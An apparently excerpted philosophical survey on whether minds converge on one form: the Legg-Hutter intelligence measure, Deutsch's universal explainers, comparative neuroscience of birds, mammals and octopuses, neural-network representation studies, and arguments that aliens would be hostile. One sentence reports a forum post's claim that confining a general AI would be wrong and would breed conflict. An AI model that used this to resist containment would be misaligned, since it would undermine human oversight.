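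An environment in their sense can be a game, a puzzle or a whole world. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. What the environment rewards determines the goal. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within this cap.

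The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), gives simpler environments more weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 5 bits gets 1/32.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58, which hardly anyone would call the intelligent answer.

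The measure gives sensible results for simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays one complicated game superbly but can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher, because it can pick up easy patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they thought some learning programs might do comparatively well against people.

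This formula expresses intelligence realism, which involves more than a common scale. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists also hold that a single universal process makes up intelligence in every system and that science can discover it. The formula ranks agents but does not show that a single process produces their scores, and Legg and Hutter said explicitly that they did not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

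Although the formula scores all minds on one scale, it is no evidence that they share one form. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward and that no real computer could run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorizing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, because they let later rewards count for less. A huge table of memorized moves and a highly capable reasoner could therefore have nearly the same score and almost nothing in common internally.

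### How the weights decide the ranking

The scale has its own problem, which two environments are enough to show. Agent A does very well in the first and poorly in the second, while Agent B does poorly in the first and well in the second.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
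| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With the first pair of weights, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and B scores 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. If we keep both agents the same and swap the weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.41. With equal weights, they tie at 0.55.

In the real formula, the weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter use the term "reference machine" for the computer that fixes the language. Suppose environment 1 is a maze and environment 2 is an auction. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe the maze in a short program, and one designed for trading software can do the same for the auction. Changing the length of one program relative to the other by two or three bits would be enough to swap the weights in the table.

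The standard defense is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. This makes program length a fairly stable measure of complexity for very long descriptions. But even a tiny translator of 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100. Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

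Eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one possible environment, an agent whose first move is left gets full reward forever, and one whose first move is right gets nothing forever. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On that machine, every agent that starts by going left scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

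Leike and Hutter used constructions of this kind to prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. An AIXI agent built around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that intelligence in the Legg-Hutter sense is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also proved that, if we include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards what the first one did and punishes what the second one did. We therefore can't avoid weights by looking for a ranking that no choice of weights could reverse. This result is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem and has the same weakness, because it counts environments that nobody will ever meet.

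The reference machines in these proofs are very contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. So the proofs show that the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine, but not that any reasonable choice would rank a stone above a person.

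Others object to the simplicity weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the razor fails. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" earns the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. On the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who never saw the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligent choices only have to succeed on average, but an average still depends on which situations are assumed to be common.

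A realist's best option is probably to base the weights on the real world instead of on a programming language. Games like the one with the gun would then count for little, because they are rare. Large differences in ability would remain under most reasonable weightings of real situations, so a person would rank above Deep Blue, and Deep Blue above a stone. Closer comparisons, such as a crow with an octopus, might well depend on whether we gave more weight to forests or to reefs. Realism would then be roughly right about large differences in ability, though pluralism would be roughly right about many of the small ones.

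### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that any mind able to create explanations can understand whatever any other such mind can. He calls these minds universal explainers.

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch first argues that the brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He says people could overcome those limits by adding hardware to their brains, including whatever hardware aliens use.

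Deutsch then considers whether some ideas might be beyond us however much hardware we added. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks so. He argues that apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and that aliens may understand something beyond it that we never will, because their brains suit it and ours don't. Deutsch replies that any part of a brain that handled such ideas would be a computer. It would exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job in us.

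If Deutsch is right, no alien could be as far above us as we are above ants, except in speed and memory. The same goes for a machine with general intelligence, which would be capable of science and art and, in principle, of falling in love and of "being good and evil". His argument therefore gives no basis for predicting whether a machine or an alien would be good or evil. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that a universal explainer would be a person with moral claims on us, and that confining it would reliably create conflict.

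Deutsch draws a sharp line between universal explainers and other animals. Patel asked him about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do so. Deutsch did not regard this as creative. In his view, a cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program that copes with new surroundings, whereas telling a story around a campfire is creative even though it needs far less programming. Sloman advised against drawing a single border of this kind, and it is hard to see what a cat could do that would count as evidence against Deutsch's view.

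The main objection is that no actual mind is universal. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and must be completely reprogrammable. Human beings have limited memory and can't wipe their brains. We may be stuck with built-in ways of organizing experience. And if a theory is too big for a brain to hold, limited memory prevents that brain from understanding it.

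Deutsch answers that we can use computers, just as we have long used pencil and paper. But following a calculation is different from understanding it. One contributor imagines working through an enormous computation by hand, with unlimited paper and time, and not knowing what the result meant. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols without knowing why anyone would want to. He accepts that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware that became part of his mind, but says that this future self still could not explain it all to him as he is now.

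So the argument seems stronger for what people could become than for what they are now. The difference might matter a great deal to anyone who met a faster and larger mind, since that mind would have hardware the person still lacked.

Universal explainers have the same reach, but two of them could each come to understand everything the other believed and still want different things.

### Whether only living things can be conscious

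Some philosophers and scientists hold that only living things can be conscious. A common reason is that feelings such as hunger and pain are part of keeping a body alive, which a computer doesn't have to do. This argument doesn't show that intelligence must take one form, because it concerns experience (what, if anything, it is like to be a creature), while Minsky's argument and the Legg-Hutter measure concern solving problems.

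Whether a machine is intelligent is a separate question from whether it feels anything. Someone can believe that no computer will ever feel anything and also that computers will prove theorems and run companies better than people do. The Legg-Hutter formula has no term for experience, so an agent that felt nothing would not score lower for it. Even Minsky's "self-awareness" refers to looking after oneself, which a machine might do without any feeling.

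Deutsch's argument covers feelings, so it conflicts with the view that consciousness requires life. He says that if someone were born without the part of the brain that produces love, a device that computed the same signals would let that person feel it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life could accept that the device would produce all the right behavior but doubt that a machine made entirely of such devices would feel anything. They could still agree with Deutsch about which theories the machine could understand.

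## What brains and neural networks show about convergence

Minsky expected separate searches to arrive at the same ideas, while pluralists expect different surroundings to produce different minds. Nobody can rerun evolution to see who is right, but biologists can compare animals that evolved intelligence separately, and computer scientists can compare neural networks trained on different data.

Researchers know birds and mammals best. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. But birds and mammals descend from the same lizardlike ancestor, and as Sungsu Kim argued about inherited similarities, a similarity between their brains is evidence about intelligence in general only if the two groups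 evolved that similarity separately.

### The same circuit from different cells

The argument is about the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, which has six layers of nerve cells that process sensory information and, in people, support language and reasoning. Birds have no neocortex. The nerve cells in their pallium are clustered, and anatomists call one large part of it the dorsal ventricular ridge.

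In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped the connections in adult pigeon brains and found that circuits in the ridge resembled those in the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles studied embryos and drew the opposite conclusion, because the neocortex and the ridge grow from different parts of the pallium. Both sides had good evidence.

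In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies that helped bring the two approaches together. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) traced how one type of circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos. The circuit's first station receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain; the second combines them; and the third sends the result out of the pallium.

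To find out when each station forms, the team injected chick embryos with a chemical that cells absorb while they copy their DNA. Neurons born around the time of the injection retain the chemical. The team injected different embryos at different stages between the fourth and ninth day, which let them work out the order in which the stations formed. They also recorded which genes were active in individual cells and where those cells were in the brain.

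The order in which the neurons form differs between species. In the chick's ridge, the receivers form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the receivers, and the neurons that combine signals form last. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, the mouse's neocortex from the upper part and the chick's ridge from a lower part that in mammals mostly produces the smell cortex and some of the amygdala. Geckos have one circuit of each kind, an upper one that forms in the mouse's order and a lower one that forms in the chick's.

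Rueda-Alaña and colleagues infer that the circuits evolved separately. They assume that when two species inherit a circuit from a common ancestor, its cells still arise in the same part of the embryo and follow the same developmental program. This is reasonable, but development can change while the adult structure stays the same, so the case for separate evolution is stronger if the cells themselves differ.

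In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues (2025) made an atlas of the cell types in the chicken pallium and compared it with atlases for mice and reptiles. All of these animals share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, are similar across species in the region of the hippocampus but have mostly diverged elsewhere. There are a few exceptions. For example, neurons in the mesopallium, one part of the bird pallium, have gene activity like that of neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex.

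Zaremba's team also found that some neurons in the chicken start out in quite different regions, near the top of the pallium and lower down, and become much more alike late in development. Adult cells can therefore resemble each other without a common origin, which weakens Karten's inference. The finding also weakens the assumption on Puelles's side that different regions of the embryo must produce different types of neuron.

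Birds and mammals seem to have built similar circuits independently, but from brain regions and some parts that both inherited. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used machine learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and found very similar enhancer patterns in inhibitory neurons across species. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles*, which compares turtles and geckos, concludes that the common ancestor probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium.

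This result can support either the view that intelligence must take one form or the view that it can take many. Birds and mammals arrived at the same three-station design, and a mathematical model in Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' study suggests that similar functional demands shaped it in both. Marco Grillo, a member of the team, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). García-Moreno emphasizes the differences, saying in the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) that evolution has found "multiple solutions for building complex brains."

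They describe different levels. The architecture is similar, but the cells that make it up are partly different. This is encouraging for defenders of multiple realizability, though a critic could point out that all the cells are neurons.

The headline that intelligence evolved twice overstates what the experiments found. The developmental study traced sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos, which are not the animals people associate with planning and tool use. To show that planning evolved separately on the same design, researchers would have to find out how crows and apes plan, and then compare the circuits involved.

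### The octopus

Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain within vertebrates, but that the possibilities are less constrained outside them.

The ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago, and their last common ancestor probably resembled a small worm. In the 1960s the British zoologist J. Z. Young counted roughly 500 million neurons in an octopus, about two-thirds of them in the arms. The central part of the brain forms a ring around the gullet, and a large lobe behind each eye processes vision. Each arm has its own nerve cord. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, stimulated the arm, and saw it stretch out in nearly the normal way.

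An octopus has no pallium or thalamus, and no vertebrate three-station circuit. It can still solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids, escape from aquarium tanks and carry shells to use as shields. If these abilities count as intelligence, intelligence does not require the vertebrate layout, or even a brain that directs most of the body's movements in detail.

Octopuses need a brain region called the vertical lobe for certain kinds of learning. Binyamin Hochner's laboratory in Jerusalem found that connections between neurons there grow stronger after intense use and stay that way, much as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. The overall plan of an octopus's brain is very different from a mammal's, but both store experience in a similar way. It is harder to say how closely the resulting abilities match, because researchers have run few fair comparisons of octopuses with crows or apes.

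### What one planet can prove

Simon Conway Morris, a paleontologist at Cambridge, thinks that cases like these reveal something general about life. His book *Life's Solution* (2003) collects a great many examples of convergent evolution, from camera-like eyes to complex societies. He argues that only a few designs work well, so evolution keeps finding them, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once life had a suitable planet and enough time. (He suspects that suitable planets are very rare, so we may still be alone.)

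He was arguing against Stephen Jay Gould, who had claimed in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, humans would almost certainly not appear again.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell objects that counting examples is not enough, because evolution might repeat itself for two different reasons. One is that the environment favors a particular solution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because water resists any fast swimmer, and we should expect the same shape in an ocean on another planet. The other is that related animals inherit the same machinery for building bodies, which makes some changes easy and others nearly impossible. Repetition of this second kind shows what that machinery tends to produce, and alien life would not have the same machinery.

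By this standard, birds and mammals are mixed evidence. Their circuits evolved separately, but from the same subdivisions of the pallium and with many of the same inhibitory cells, so similarities between them should not be very surprising. Octopuses are better evidence because so little of their brain plan comes from an ancestor they share with us. But even they inherited the basic genes that animals share, and they live with the same sunlight and gravity as we do, among prey and predators that also evolved on Earth.

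Powell thinks that brains able to build up a picture of the animal's surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and their relatives. That makes it reasonable to expect simple minds wherever there is something like animal life. He is much more doubtful about technological intelligence like ours, which has appeared only once.

Conway Morris could reply that we should expect only one case so far, since the first species to build cities leaves little room for a second. That may be so, but then the single case fits his theory without supporting it. We can also infer little about the odds from our own existence, since we would be here to discuss the matter whether human intelligence was likely or extremely unlikely. Powell's view seems safer, because the evidence from Earth supports convergence on brains and learning far better than convergence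 on minds that do science.

### How to compare two networks

Artificial neural networks share no ancestor with animals, so they offer a different test of convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. Under this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner can recover that world from either.

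A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces from an input, such as a picture. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the third number in one has no particular connection with the third number in the other. But they can check whether inputs that get similar lists in one network also get similar lists in the other.

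Suppose we have 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures that a vision network places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures among the ten, the score for that picture is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all 1,024 pictures. It is 1 if the neighbors always match, and would average 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, for two unrelated networks.

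Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more tasks were more like one another. They then compared vision networks with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the items it represented as similar matched those the vision networks represented as similar, even though it had learned from text alone. But the score reached only 0.16, which is well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

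They gave three reasons to expect convergence:

1. A representation that serves many tasks has to meet more demands than one that serves a few, so fewer representations will do.
2. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.
3. Networks favor simple ways of fitting their data, which should lead them to the same solutions. (This is close to Minsky's argument from sparseness.)

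They also proved a version of the claim for an idealized world, in which a network learns to distinguish things that occur close together in time from things paired at random. The network does this best when the similarity it assigns to two things matches the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. For example, if snow appears in 10 percent of scenes and skis in 2 percent, chance would put them together in 0.2 percent. If they occur together in 1 percent, that is five times as often, so their similarity is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6.

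If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence, then pictures of snow and skis will occur together exactly as often as sentences about them. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences will therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant.

Colors give some support to this outside the idealized world. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colors are from how often they occur together in images, and compared these estimates with the similarities language models had learned from text. Both roughly matched how people perceive colors.

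Most pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a photograph could express "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the proof does not cover cases where one medium leaves something out.

### The hypothesis after two years of tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Some measures of similarity rise when the lists of numbers being compared get longer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances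 to match by luck.

To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that the pairs no longer matched, then repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find the scores that chance alone produces. They then rescaled the results so that a score chance would exceed at most 5 percent of the time became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. If that threshold were 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 would become (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

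They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and centered kernel alignment, a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore agreed more about which items are neighbors, but showed little sign of converging on the same overall arrangement or even on the same distances between neighbors. Similarly, two people might draw maps that put the same towns next to each other but give the country different shapes.

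Even the agreement about neighbors soon came into question.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a collection of 1,024 pictures is very small. The nearest neighbor of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle in the collection, so both networks choose it. In a collection of millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices no longer agree even though both make sense.

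The scores fell sharply when they enlarged the collection:

| Size of collection | Score for the ten nearest neighbors | Score for the single nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So networks of the same kind can represent fine detail consistently, but vision and language networks arrange it differently. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbors at 1 percent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, which suggests that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was mostly agreement about broad categories.

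Among newer language models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge did not align better with vision, although the older results predicted they would. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language prediction. Longer captions helped, but with little gain beyond 100 to 250 words, which makes it less likely that the captions had merely left out too much.

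In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think that both re-tests claimed too much. They show that the correction for luck can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. When they instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or the end of the networks, the overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement is still an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall in the larger collections to a change of scale, because the ten nearest items are much closer together in a collection of millions.

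Koepke and colleagues would accept much of that last point, since they argue that the larger collection tests finer distinctions. The disagreement is about what this means. Two networks with the same representation would agree at every scale, so the low scores count against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Agreement about broad categories persisted in all of these tests.

The cause of this convergence is less clear. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging but argues that they are converging on how people use words and images, under the constraints of the physical world. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Huh and colleagues likewise noted that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This is Powell's objection with human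 data in place of a common ancestor. A more independent test would use networks trained on data that no person had selected or described, such as the echoes a bat hears.

### Which kinds of likeness the evidence supports

Convergence is best supported for broad concepts and some features of architecture. Networks that learn from pictures and from text tend to group the same sorts of things together. This fits Minsky's view, but it is weak evidence about aliens because the data come from humans. Birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits, but octopuses behave intelligently with a very different brain plan. There is little evidence that fine-grained concepts converge, and none of these studies compares whole profiles of abilities.

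None of these studies measures goals, either. A nearest-neighbor score shows which pictures a network groups together, but not what a person or system would do with them. The pallium studies are about circuits that process the senses. Hunger, aggression and attachment depend heavily on other parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus, which birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. If a crow and a chimpanzee share some motives, that ancestry may be the reason, and neither an alien nor a computer program would have it.

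## The case that alien or artificial minds would be hostile

An alien's ancestors may have lived much as ours did. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch thinks they probably hunted, and that their descendants would keep some of a hunter's aggression.

### Descent from hunters

Schulze-Makuch writes in Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* that he expects hunting to promote intelligence. An antelope needs less cunning to eat grass than a lion needs to catch prey. A wolf is weaker than a mountain lion, so it has to anticipate its prey's next move and communicate with its pack. Very good hunters risk running out of prey and eventually need a steadier food supply. Humans found one in farming, which takes even more communication and social structure. An alien species that developed this way might give up hunting long before it built a radio telescope, but Schulze-Makuch expects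 it to stay somewhat aggressive because it had to fight its way to the top of the food chain.

The argument makes two causal claims, that hunting makes a lineage clever and that it leaves the lineage aggressive. Clever animals whose ancestors ate plants, perhaps elephants, would be evidence against the first claim, as would hunters that never became clever, perhaps crocodiles. But a few exceptions can't refute a tendency, so testing the claim requires checking whether hunters have larger brains across many species. The comparison with the antelope is also one-sided, because an antelope that can anticipate the lion lives longer, and hunting should therefore favor intelligence in prey as well.

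The claim about aggression is weaker. A wolf that kills deer for food need not want to rule over them. Schulze-Makuch himself thinks that a species can't build a complex society if it is too aggressive. He contrasts chimpanzees and gorillas, whose males compete and intimidate, with *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human ancestor that lived more than four million years ago. In his view, females of that species chose their partners, which reduced aggression and made groups more tolerant of outsiders and new tools. Nobody has observed this behavior, since only fossils remain. He considers misunderstanding a bigger threat from aliens than a desire to dominate.

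A different account of human intelligence gives a better reason to expect hostility. In Live Science's *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?*, the anthropologist Mark Flinn argues that other people came to matter more to our ancestors' survival than food or predators did. Human rivals copy winning strategies, so each generation had to be a little cleverer than the last. If he is right, intelligence grew out of rivalry with other minds, which is closer to hostility than hunting is.

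However, much of this competition consisted of winning friends and building coalitions. Any species that travels in space must get huge numbers of individuals to work together, so it can't be aggressive all the time. This is the best objection to both accounts, but it is limited because armies also cooperate very well. Flinn points out that only humans form lasting alliances between groups, and he isn't sure aliens would.

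In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base the case for hostility on natural selection rather than hunting. They argue that any alien mind, even a machine built by other aliens, almost certainly traces back to natural selection. Because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces altruism only under special conditions, they find it plausible that aliens would share our selfishness and hunger for power. This seems a good reason for caution, but those special conditions held for us, and presumably for any species that builds a civilization.

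### The lesson of Columbus

According to Live Science, Stephen Hawking told the newspaper *El País* that alien visitors would put us in the position of Native Americans when Columbus landed. He said such aliens might be nomads "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they can reach." The geographer Jared Diamond had made a similar comparison in 1999. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) quotes Diamond's warning that aliens might kill, infect, conquer or enslave us, as people have done when they discovered unfamiliar humans and apes.

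The comparison assumes a large gap in power, and there are good reasons to expect one. We have had radio for little more than a century, and two civilizations that arose separately would almost never reach that stage at the same time. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. Anyone who came here would also have mastered interstellar travel, which we have not.

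The best objection to Hawking's analogy is that a gap in power doesn't give aliens a motive to harm us. The Spanish crossed the Atlantic for gold, land and labor, and it's not obvious that aliens would need any of these from us. Korhonen argues that a crew can survive a voyage between stars only if its ship recycles nearly everything, and that a civilization with this technology could live comfortably at home. If it wanted raw materials, it could mine asteroids that nobody would defend.

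Korhonen adds that even very unequal societies can gain from trade, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. This argument is less convincing because it shows that trade is better than no contact, but not that trade is better than conquest. Europeans in the Americas both traded with the people there and conquered them.

Baum and colleagues thought most writers on alien contact had picked one outcome to suit their hopes or fears, so they tried to list the whole range of possible outcomes.

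| Result for humanity | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | We learn that we are not alone; aliens teach us science or help us avoid a catastrophe; we defeat an attacker and study its technology |
| Neutral | Aliens hide, live too far away or don't want to talk; we find them dull or a mild nuisance |
| Intentional harm | Selfish aliens eat, enslave or attack us; unselfish aliens destroy us for the good of others |
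| Unintentional harm | Aliens bring a disease, an invasive species, runaway machines or a computer virus, or demoralize us |

They gave no probabilities and warned that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. The list still shows that kindness would not guarantee our safety. Aliens who valued all lives equally might conclude that our resources could support more lives without us. They might also see our rapid growth as a threat to other civilizations and stop it early.

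Baum and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. If a civilization could keep expanding exponentially, it would probably have reached us by now. Since none has, any aliens we meet are more likely to use resources sustainably and have no need of our planet. The exception would be a civilization that expands as fast as it sustainably can. The lack of contact could also have other explanations, such as there being no aliens to meet.

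Hawking's warning matters in practice because some people want to send messages to the stars. David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, opposes sending them until there has been a broad international discussion. A small group would be taking a risk on everyone's behalf, and nobody can call a radio signal back. Douglas Vakoch, head of METI International, which is devoted to such messages, replies that any aliens able to reach us could already detect our radio and television signals. Our earliest broadcasts have travelled about a hundred light years.

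The dispute depends largely on how well aliens can listen. If they can already pick up our broadcasts, silence won't protect us. Otherwise, a powerful beam aimed at their star could reveal us to them, and Brin's worry applies. Vakoch's argument covers only aliens with excellent receivers, but a message might reach others too. Baum and colleagues recommend beginning with simple mathematics. They fear that descriptions of human DNA, which earlier messages included, could help a malicious listener design a biological weapon.

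### Fear without malice

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who shoot whatever they find because they can't tell who is dangerous. Liu's two axioms are that survival is a civilization's first need, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) argues that the novel's conclusion also depends on two conditions, that neither side can verify the other's intentions and that a weak civilization can quickly become strong.

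This is Hobbes's diffidence on a larger scale, and physics makes the fear reasonable. Korhonen calculates that a one-ton spacecraft moving at half the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half that of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. The ability to visit a neighboring civilization could therefore be a threat in itself. American planners reasoned similarly in 1954, when a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States.

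The argument can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that the other civilization is hostile, L the loss if it attacks, C the cost of striking it now, and G the value of cooperating with it if it is friendly. It makes sense to strike when

p × L > C + (1 − p) × G

Suppose the chance that the other side is hostile is 1 percent, the loss from a strike is 5 and the gain from cooperation is 20. The right-hand side is then 5 + 0.99 × 20 = 24.8.

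| Possible loss | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of striking, including lost cooperation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 24.8 | Wait |
| 10,000 | 100 | 24.8 | Strike |

The decision changes when the possible loss passes 2,480, but nobody knows how to measure any of these quantities. If cooperation is worth nothing, the right-hand side falls to 5 and striking is better in both rows. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, striking is better at any probability above zero. The argument's grim conclusion therefore depends on numbers that the axioms don't provide.

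The rule also leaves out retaliation. Korhonen lists four conditions for an attacker to escape punishment: it must identify every important target, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and not be attacked in turn by another civilization. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure of each, the chance is about 34 percent.

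In the earlier case, where the possible loss is 10,000, retaliation that inflicted a tenth of that loss would add 185 to the expected loss from striking (an 18.5 percent chance of losing 1,000). The total would be 209.8, so waiting would be better. Retaliation that inflicted only a hundredth would add 18.5, for a total of 43.3, and striking would be better again. Korhonen suggests that a threat anywhere in this range could deter an attack, so his own figures don't determine whether striking is better. He also multiplies the four probabilities as if they were independent. If one mistake, such as bad intelligence, caused all the failures at once, the chance of punishment could be as low as 5 percent.

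Still, distance makes high confidence difficult. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and its weapons would take at least 200 more to arrive. In those 400 years, the target might have settled other worlds. Korhonen compares the attacker to a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailboats off a modern beach resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

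Survivors could defeat the purpose of the strike. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing in number by 1 percent a year could repopulate the Earth in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, which is still very short on a galactic scale. A weak-looking civilization might also be bait that a stronger one had set out to expose aggressors. Korhonen thinks that sending messages is fairly safe because a paranoid listener would have to suspect such a trap.

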